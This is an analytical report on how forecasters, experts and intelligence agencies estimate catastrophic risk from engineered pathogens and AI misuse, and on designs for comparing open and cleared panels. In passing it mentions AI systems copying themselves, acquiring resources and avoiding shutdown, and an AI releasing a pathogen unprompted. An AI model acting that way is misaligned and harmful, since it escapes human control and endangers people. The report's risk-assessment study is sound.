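The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022, contains one of the largest recorded disagreements about engineered diseases. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialised in biological risk. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Williams gives the medians from the final survey:

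| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

Superforecasters and experts differ a hundredfold on extinction from an engineered pathogen, mostly because they disagree about what happens after an epidemic has started. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely the group thinks extinction would be if a catastrophe had already occurred. The result is about 1 in 80 for superforecasters (0.01 ÷ 0.8) and 1 in 3 for the experts (1 ÷ 3). The groups differ by a factor of less than four on how likely a catastrophe is, and by a factor of about 27 on how likely it would then be to leave almost nobody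 alive. Intelligence on terrorists could help with the smaller disagreement, but hardly with the larger one, which is about biology and how societies would respond.

Selection probably contributed too. The final survey included 73 superforecasters but only seven biorisk experts, so the experts' median is the fourth-highest of seven answers. Even if those seven were a random sample of a larger profession, the 95% confidence interval for that profession's median would run from their lowest answer to their highest. They were not a random sample. Eight of the original 14 experts were graduate students, and Williams lists no roles or fields in intelligence or defence. Williams told a reader that the institute had recruited some experts through organisations concerned with existential risk, and that they were probably more worried than a typical group of health security specialists.

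Between the tournament's first and last surveys, superforecasters lowered their estimate of the probability of extinction from engineered pathogens by about a factor of ten, while the experts raised theirs slightly. The loss of half the experts does not explain these changes, because the same pattern appears among people who completed both surveys.

This gap is also poor evidence that debate fails, because participants gave their numbers without reasons. The institute kept the question out of the main tournament because it feared that written arguments about how a disease could kill everyone might be dangerous. Participants did discuss a milder outcome, an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of the population within five years. The median forecasts for that outcome were 4% among superforecasters and 10.25% among biorisk experts.

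Other answers suggest that some participants had trouble with small numbers. The institute asked how many times by 2050 a state would use a biological weapon that killed more than 100,000 people, and how many times anyone else would. The experts' median was zero for both questions, while the superforecasters' medians added up to about 0.19. Someone who sees a 5% chance of one such attack should answer 0.05, so many experts either rounded down or believed that an attack on that scale was impossible before 2050. That belief would be hard to reconcile with a 3% chance of a far larger catastrophe by 2100, unless they expected it to come late in the century or from an accident. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates to the specific ways an attack might happen, or may have had in mind a route the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen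 without human direction.

Participants also could not agree whether the starting base rate should include attempted and suspected attacks, or attacks that someone would have carried out if a weapon had been available. Most counted only successful attacks, which gave a base rate of zero for most of the questions about weapons.

### Accuracy on the questions that have resolved

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. If one group had been clearly more accurate, readers would have had reason to prefer its estimates of extinction risk.

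The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the existing trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

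The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. This is good evidence for combining answers, but it doesn't settle the choice between 0.3% and 2.3% in the five-panelist example, because 38 short-term questions can't show which rule works best for very rare events.

On AI, the experts were less wrong. Four questions asked about AI's scores on three tests and about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%. Multiplying the ratios for the four questions gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts:

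(21.4 ÷ 9.3) × (25 ÷ 7.2) × (43.5 ÷ 20.1) × (8.6 ÷ 2.3) ≈ 65.

But the four questions were not independent. AI improved faster than most people expected, and that one surprise affected all four, just as the ceasefire would affect all ten test questions about terrorism. If the four count as a single observation, the odds are closer to 3 to 1. The four questions were also about AI progress, and most of the AI experts had not answered the questions about pathogens.

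The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views about long-term risks were all close to zero. Weighting participants by their short-term accuracy, the idea behind Cooke's method, would therefore have given no clear reason to raise or lower the estimates of extinction.

### A structured debate about AI risk

One explanation for the tournament's lack of agreement was that participants had not engaged seriously with one another. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite prizes for good arguments. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their beliefs, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most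 worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term. These participants also overestimated how worried others were, an error that could distort any method that relies on panelists' predictions of one another.

The institute then tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 22 people for a project on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a much broader question than misuse. The worried group put the probability at about 25% and the sceptical group at about 0.1%. Each participant spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the problem. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that by the end the participants mostly understood one another's arguments but had hardly changed their views.

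Their main task was to find cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. On average, the best of these would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. One crux was whether an independent organisation such as METR would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. Without it, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09%, so they would learn little from the most likely outcome.

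The project found that the worried group and the sceptics disagreed mainly about how soon the danger from AI would arrive. Both groups put the probability of very powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Karger concluded that different long-term expectations and worldviews explained the disagreement better than poor discussion or different short-term forecasts did.

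A panel on epidemics could use the same procedure at less expense, because many of its cruxes would be narrower. A panelist who estimates 0.01% and one who estimates 1% could each say how much a new laboratory trial, or a reliable count of failed plots, would change their estimate. If the count would bring their estimates closer, they disagree about facts that a government may hold. If neither result would change their estimates much, more access would not help.

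### The origin of COVID-19

Officials who can read the relevant files also disagree. US intelligence agencies have investigated since 2020 whether COVID-19 spread naturally from an animal or began with a laboratory accident. In a declassified report of June 2023, ODNI said that the National Intelligence Council and four agencies favoured a natural origin, the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory-related one, and the CIA and another agency were undecided. In January 2025 the CIA came to favour a research-related origin, with low confidence. Officials said the change came from a fresh look at existing material, not from new intelligence.

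ODNI said in 2021 that the agencies differed largely in how they weighed intelligence reports against scientific publications and how they treated the gaps in both. The agencies had much the same classified evidence, so differences in what they knew explain little of their disagreement. Different starting assumptions about how often laboratories have accidents probably explain more.

The wording may also exaggerate the disagreement. "Low confidence" describes the quality of the evidence and gives no probability. Two agencies that put the chance of a laboratory accident at 45% and 55% would appear on opposite sides. By contrast, German newspapers reported in March 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service had in 2020 put the probability of a laboratory origin at 80% to 95%.

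Superforecasters without classified access reached a different conclusion. Good Judgment asked more than 50 of them to debate the question starting in December 2023, and by March 2024 their combined estimate was 74% for a natural origin and about 25% for a research accident. Nobody can score either estimate, because the origin remains unproven. The superforecasters' figure was well within the range of views inside the US government, so a reader could not have told from the numbers alone who had seen the classified files.

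The rough calculation turned a 20% chance of a laboratory origin into a baseline risk of 0.3% a year. The same calculation gives about 0.4% with the superforecasters' 25% and 1.3% with the bottom of the German range. This threefold difference comes from disagreement about the laboratory origin, not from assumptions about terrorists or AI.

The comparison with secret weapons work has limits. The records that could settle the origin of COVID-19, if they still exist, are probably in China, and American officials may never have seen them. Those officials had only fragments of the evidence, as they did before the invasion of Iraq. Officials whose agency had a reliable source inside a terrorist group would disagree much less.

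## Checking open panels against people with current access

Cleared reviewers can't be relied on to give an open panel the right answer, because officials who read the same files disagreed about the origin of COVID-19. They might still warn the panel that its estimate of how often people attempt misuse is far too low, or confirm that nothing in the files contradicts it. The best-documented test of what access adds is a US government assessment of bioterrorism that outside scientists then reviewed.

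### An assessment from inside government

A presidential directive of April 2004 required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess the threat from biological weapons every two years. DHS finished its first assessment in January 2006 and classified it. Okutani (2007), in *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC*, reports that the contractor, Battelle, did the work in nine months.

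The assessment covered 28 pathogens and toxins. It used an event tree, a diagram of possible sequences of events, with 17 stages running from the terrorists' decision to attack to the detection of the release. Experts gave a probability to every option at every branch. A computer multiplied the probabilities along each path, then multiplied the result by the likely number of deaths. The National Research Council's later review, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, calculated that each pathogen could have up to 350 million paths and needed at least 5,448 separate probabilities.

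Accounts differ on who supplied these probabilities. The National Research Council found that most of the experts came from Battelle. In a written reply, DHS (2008) said that intelligence analysts had provided the probabilities of terrorists' choices after discussing what terrorists want and how they decide. Both accounts may be right if Battelle's staff handled the technical stages. Outsiders can't check this because DHS declassified only parts of the assessment.

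Whoever supplied the numbers, an open panel couldn't have used the assessment to check whether 0.3% a year was too high or too low, because DHS reported each pathogen's risk only as a share of the total. If terrorists had tried ten times as often with every pathogen, the shares would have stayed the same. The event tree began with an attempt rate, which could take four values, but the reviewers called that stage a "distracting embellishment" and advised DHS to delete it.

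Yet intelligence should help most with estimating the attempt rate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes May 2006 testimony by the director of the National Counterproliferation Center, a US intelligence office, that the key questions for intelligence agencies were "primarily not highly technical" and concerned what actual adversaries intended and could do.

When people with access have little intelligence on a threat, they may judge it mostly by what is technically possible. An American scientific committee did this in 1942 when assessing German and Japanese biological weapons. According to Okutani, it assumed German programmes that did not exist and expected Japan to work on much the same weapons as the United States, while Japan was dropping plague-infested fleas. The American programme that followed cost more than $44 million by the end of the war.

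### Fixed probabilities for people who adapt

DHS asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academies, to review the 2006 assessment. The committee's final report, published in September 2008, advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults.

The main objection was that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or equipment failures. Experts estimated how likely terrorists were to choose each target and pathogen, and these probabilities stayed the same whatever the government did. But terrorists can see some defences and change their plans. The committee therefore wanted DHS to derive the probability of each choice from a model of terrorists' goals instead of entering it as an input.

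A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose terrorists can choose between pathogen A, which would kill 1,000 people, and pathogen B, which would kill 600. Experts give an 80% chance that they choose A. The expected number of deaths from an attack is

0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 600 = 920.

A new vaccine then cuts the deaths from A to 100. If the experts' probabilities stay the same, expected deaths fall to 200, a drop of 78%. If the terrorists hear about the vaccine and switch to B, expected deaths fall only to 600, a drop of 35%. A government that relied on the fixed probabilities would think the vaccine was more than twice as useful as it was.

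DHS replied that its analysts had already accounted for terrorists' intelligence in their probabilities. Committee member Stephen Pollock had said at a February 2007 meeting that this was possible. DHS also argued that the committee's alternatives assumed terrorists always knew which attack would kill the most people, although even the US government could not reliably predict that. A realistic model would need data on what terrorists *believe* an attack would achieve, and DHS said that nobody had any.

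The reply weakens the case for the committee's models, but it doesn't justify using fixed probabilities. An analyst can allow for clever terrorists, but the answer still applies only to the defences the analyst had in mind. To compare vaccines, detectors or other measures, DHS would have had to ask analysts again about each one. The committee's approach avoids that work but assumes near-perfect terrorists, and the committee said the approach would give a conservative estimate of risk.

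Panels on AI misuse can make the same mistake. If one company adds strong safeguards to its model, some attackers will switch to one they can download and alter. A panel that estimates the share of attackers using each model, and then holds those shares fixed, will overstate what the safeguards achieve. Righetti avoids part of this problem by assuming a higher attempt rate when AI makes success more likely.

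Five members of the committee (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) made their case more dramatically in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They argued that the DHS method would have made the attacks of 11 September 2001 look insignificant, because experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of aircraft as weapons. This argument is weaker than it seems, because any detailed attack scenario has a small probability, including the one that later occurs, and the total risk is the sum over thousands of such scenarios. The method would have failed in 2001 if experts had left out the scenario that occurred or had set the sum too low.

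### Errors that access did not prevent

Other faults had nothing to do with secrets or with terrorists. DHS asked experts for a range around each probability, although the National Research Council showed that only the average affected the expected result. The assessment also contained a wrong formula for repeated attacks. If terrorists who have succeeded once have a 90% chance of succeeding each further time, until the authorities stop them, the expected number of attacks is

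1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.

The formula in the assessment gave 1.25. After the committee pointed out the error, Battelle offered a new formula, which gave 91. A competent outsider could have found the error without a clearance, but only after seeing the original formula.

DHS accepted only one of the alleged mathematical errors and said that it had not affected the results. It also said that the committee had reviewed the wrong model of how diseases spread, one proposed for the 2008 assessment and not used in 2006. DHS defended expressing each risk as a share of the total, saying that this suited the White House staff who used the results and could easily be reversed. It added that a simpler method, run alongside the event tree, had confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings. Readers without the classified report can't check much of this for themselves.

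DHS was also in an awkward position because it had to approve the release of a review that criticised its own work. The National Academies sent it the draft in January 2008 so that its officials could check for classified information, and DHS sent back a detailed rebuttal as well. Correcting factual errors before publication is reasonable, and nothing suggests that DHS removed criticism on the pretext of secrecy. DHS later promised on its website to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, which left the department to decide which ones qualified.

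### Other ways to use people with access

Cleared people can help without producing the whole estimate, by reviewing it, judging a single part of it or answering the same questions as an open panel.

| Arrangement | What cleared people add | What the public sees | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS assessment of 2006 | Probabilities of terrorists' choices | Parts of the method | Some of the mathematics |
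| Cleared advisory committee | A review of secret work | A report that has passed a security check | The argument, but not the restricted evidence |
| Judges appointed by the security agencies | Scores for plans and designs | Whether AI has crossed a threshold | The design of the trial and how far the judges differed |
| Government tests of AI models | Secret questions, or expert marking of answers | Selected findings | Very little |
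| Paired panels | Answers to the open panel's questions | A yes or a no | Everything about the open panel |

Advisory committees have the longest history. Righetti cites a warning about rare events from JASON, a group of scientists. Most of its members hold clearances, and many of its reports to government agencies are secret. The National Academies can also appoint cleared members and put sensitive findings in a restricted version of a report. In July 2004 one of their committees delivered a classified report on how terrorists might attack stores of spent nuclear fuel. The public version came out in April 2005, after months of argument with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission over what it could contain. Before it came out, the commission sent Congress an unclassified rebuttal of the classified report.

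The National Academies are now conducting a study, *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence*, which combines an international workshop with a report that the committee has to agree on. It covers how to respond to new biological threats designed with AI, develop vaccines and drugs faster, and reduce the risks. The study could improve public knowledge of the technology, but its remit doesn't centre on how many people would try to use it.

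The committee has 15 members, most of them biologists, doctors or computer scientists. Three have worked on national security in the US government. Samantha Arnett, who investigates misuse at OpenAI, previously worked at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and on the National Security Council staff. Elizabeth Cameron served twice on that staff. Stephanie Guerra, now at RAND, led work on the national security risks of AI at the Commerce Department's testing centre. The National Academies' biographies of the members list no current clearances. Several members work in South Korea, Singapore, India, South Africa or Britain, which would make it hard to share American secrets with the full committee. The committee therefore resembles an open panel that includes a few former officials.

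### Judges and tests for AI models

Righetti would give people from the security agencies a narrower job. He proposes three thresholds for dangerous AI skills, and judges appointed by the US national security community would decide whether two of them had been crossed. The first would be crossed if most of the judges thought that a pathogen designed with AI would probably cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. For the second, science graduates would spend two weeks writing an attack plan with AI, and the threshold would be crossed if the judges' scores for the plans averaged at least 7 out of 9. The third depends on how many people succeed at a laboratory task, so it needs no judges.

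This is a sensible use of access because a cleared judge may know which weaknesses in a plan the authorities would notice, and organisers can publish a score without publishing the plan. RAND used a similar nine-point scale in a study published in January 2024 and found no significant difference between plans that teams wrote with and without AI. Organisers could make the scores more trustworthy by hiding from the judges which plans involved AI and by reporting how much the judges disagreed.

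The voting rule also needs care, because a majority vote can give a different result from the average estimate. Righetti suggests that "probably" might mean a chance above 33% that the disease would keep spreading. If three of five judges say 34% and the other two say 1%, AI crosses the threshold, although the average is 21%. If two say 90% and three say 30%, it does not, although the average is 54%. A company could therefore face new restrictions when the average estimate is lower and none when it is higher.

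Governments also test AI models themselves. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department centre where Guerra worked, makes voluntary agreements with AI companies. When the department renamed the centre in June 2025, it told CAISI to lead unclassified tests of skills that might threaten national security, including those relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and to work with the defence and intelligence agencies. President Trump's order of June 2026 added a classified process for cyber skills.

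Nuclear weapons require a different arrangement because much of the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers is secret by law. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's models in a classified setting in 2024. It later gave the company a list of warning signs, which the two used to build a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic reported that the filter was 96% accurate in early tests. Outsiders cannot repeat the classified tests, but the company can check whether the filter works on its own users' conversations.

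Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tests models before and after release and works with defence scientists on chemical and biological risks. It chooses how much to publish. Its first results, in May 2024, compared five models on more than 600 private questions about chemistry and biology. Some models could match experts with doctorates on such questions, but the institute identified the models only by colours, so readers couldn't tell which companies had made them.

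None of these tests draws on what agencies know about would-be attackers, so a company can pass them all and still have no better idea of the attempt rate.

### Asking two panels the same questions

A paired design would address that gap. An open panel and a cleared panel answer identical questions on the same dates. The organisers publish the open panel's answers in full, and the government says only whether the open range contains the cleared panel's median. For example, if the open range is 0.1% to 1% a year, a "yes" means the middle cleared estimate is between those figures.

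The comparison of the classified prediction market with volunteers on 139 shared questions came close to this, although researchers could wait for the outcomes and score both groups. Governments have also used open panels in other ways. NSI's *The New Horizons in Bioterrorism Workshop* brought together ten specialists for an unclassified discussion of possible plots and their warning signs, the first of three phases in a programme that US Special Operations Command supported. The panel's ideas went to the government, whereas a paired design would also send some information back.

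Even a yes or no can be worth a good deal. Suppose a reader gives an 80% chance that the real risk is 0.3% and a 20% chance that it is 3%, an average of 0.84%. The reader also thinks that the cleared median would be within the range 95% of the time if the lower figure is right, and 30% of the time if the higher one is, since the files may miss the danger. After a "yes", the probability of the lower figure is

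(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 93%,

and the reader's average falls to about 0.5%. After a "no", it rises to about 2.4%.

The check is less informative when the range is wide. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, and a median from cleared respondents almost anywhere in that range would have produced a "yes". The organisers should fix the rule for drawing the range before anyone answers, so that they can't secure agreement by widening it.

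A "no" would also leave the public guessing whether the cleared median was higher or lower than the open panel's, and most people would assume it was higher. The government could state the direction, but that would disclose more. Asking about the attempt rate instead of the total risk would be more useful, but the answer would come closer to revealing what the agencies have found.

Repeated questions would disclose even more. If the cleared median is somewhere between 0.001% and 10%, organisers who use each question to halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale need only five answers to locate it within a factor of about 1.3. Changes over time could be just as revealing. If the answer is "yes" one year and "no" the next, a group that has just started work on a weapon may suspect that someone has noticed. An agency could limit these disclosures by answering one broad question a year,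 after a delay, but a delayed answer is less useful to a company about to release a model.

The design also has a scientific weakness, because the panels may disagree for reasons unrelated to the classified files. Security officials, for example, may be more pessimistic than biologists. The cleared panel could answer once using only the public evidence and again after reading the files, and the change would show what the files added. The panel would also need to see the right files. Access depends on need-to-know as well as clearance, so an agency could withhold the most relevant reports even from a panel with high clearances.

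Selective release is harder to prevent. When the US government published its case on Iraqi weapons in October 2002, the public paper left out many of the doubts and dissents in the classified estimate. An agency that takes part in a paired design could do something similar by publishing only the answers it likes. Suppose, in the example above, that it publishes 90% of "yes" answers but only 20% of "no" answers. Before any release, the chance of a "no" is 18%. If the agency then says nothing, the chance that it is hiding a "no" is

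(0.18 × 0.8) ÷ (0.18 × 0.8 + 0.82 × 0.1) ≈ 64%.

Silence would therefore worry informed readers and reassure everyone else.

An agency may prefer either answer. A "no" on the high side could help it ask for money, while a "yes" might suggest that its expensive secrets add little. Parnell and colleagues recommended that an independent panel of senior specialists oversee the DHS assessment and report on its progress to government leaders and others with a stake in it. A similar body that has clearances, and whose budget doesn't depend on the result, could hold both sets of answers, check that the cleared panel saw the relevant files, and publish the yes or no on a date fixed in advance. It could also keep the cleared panel's numbers for later release, so historians could at least check whether the government had told the truth.
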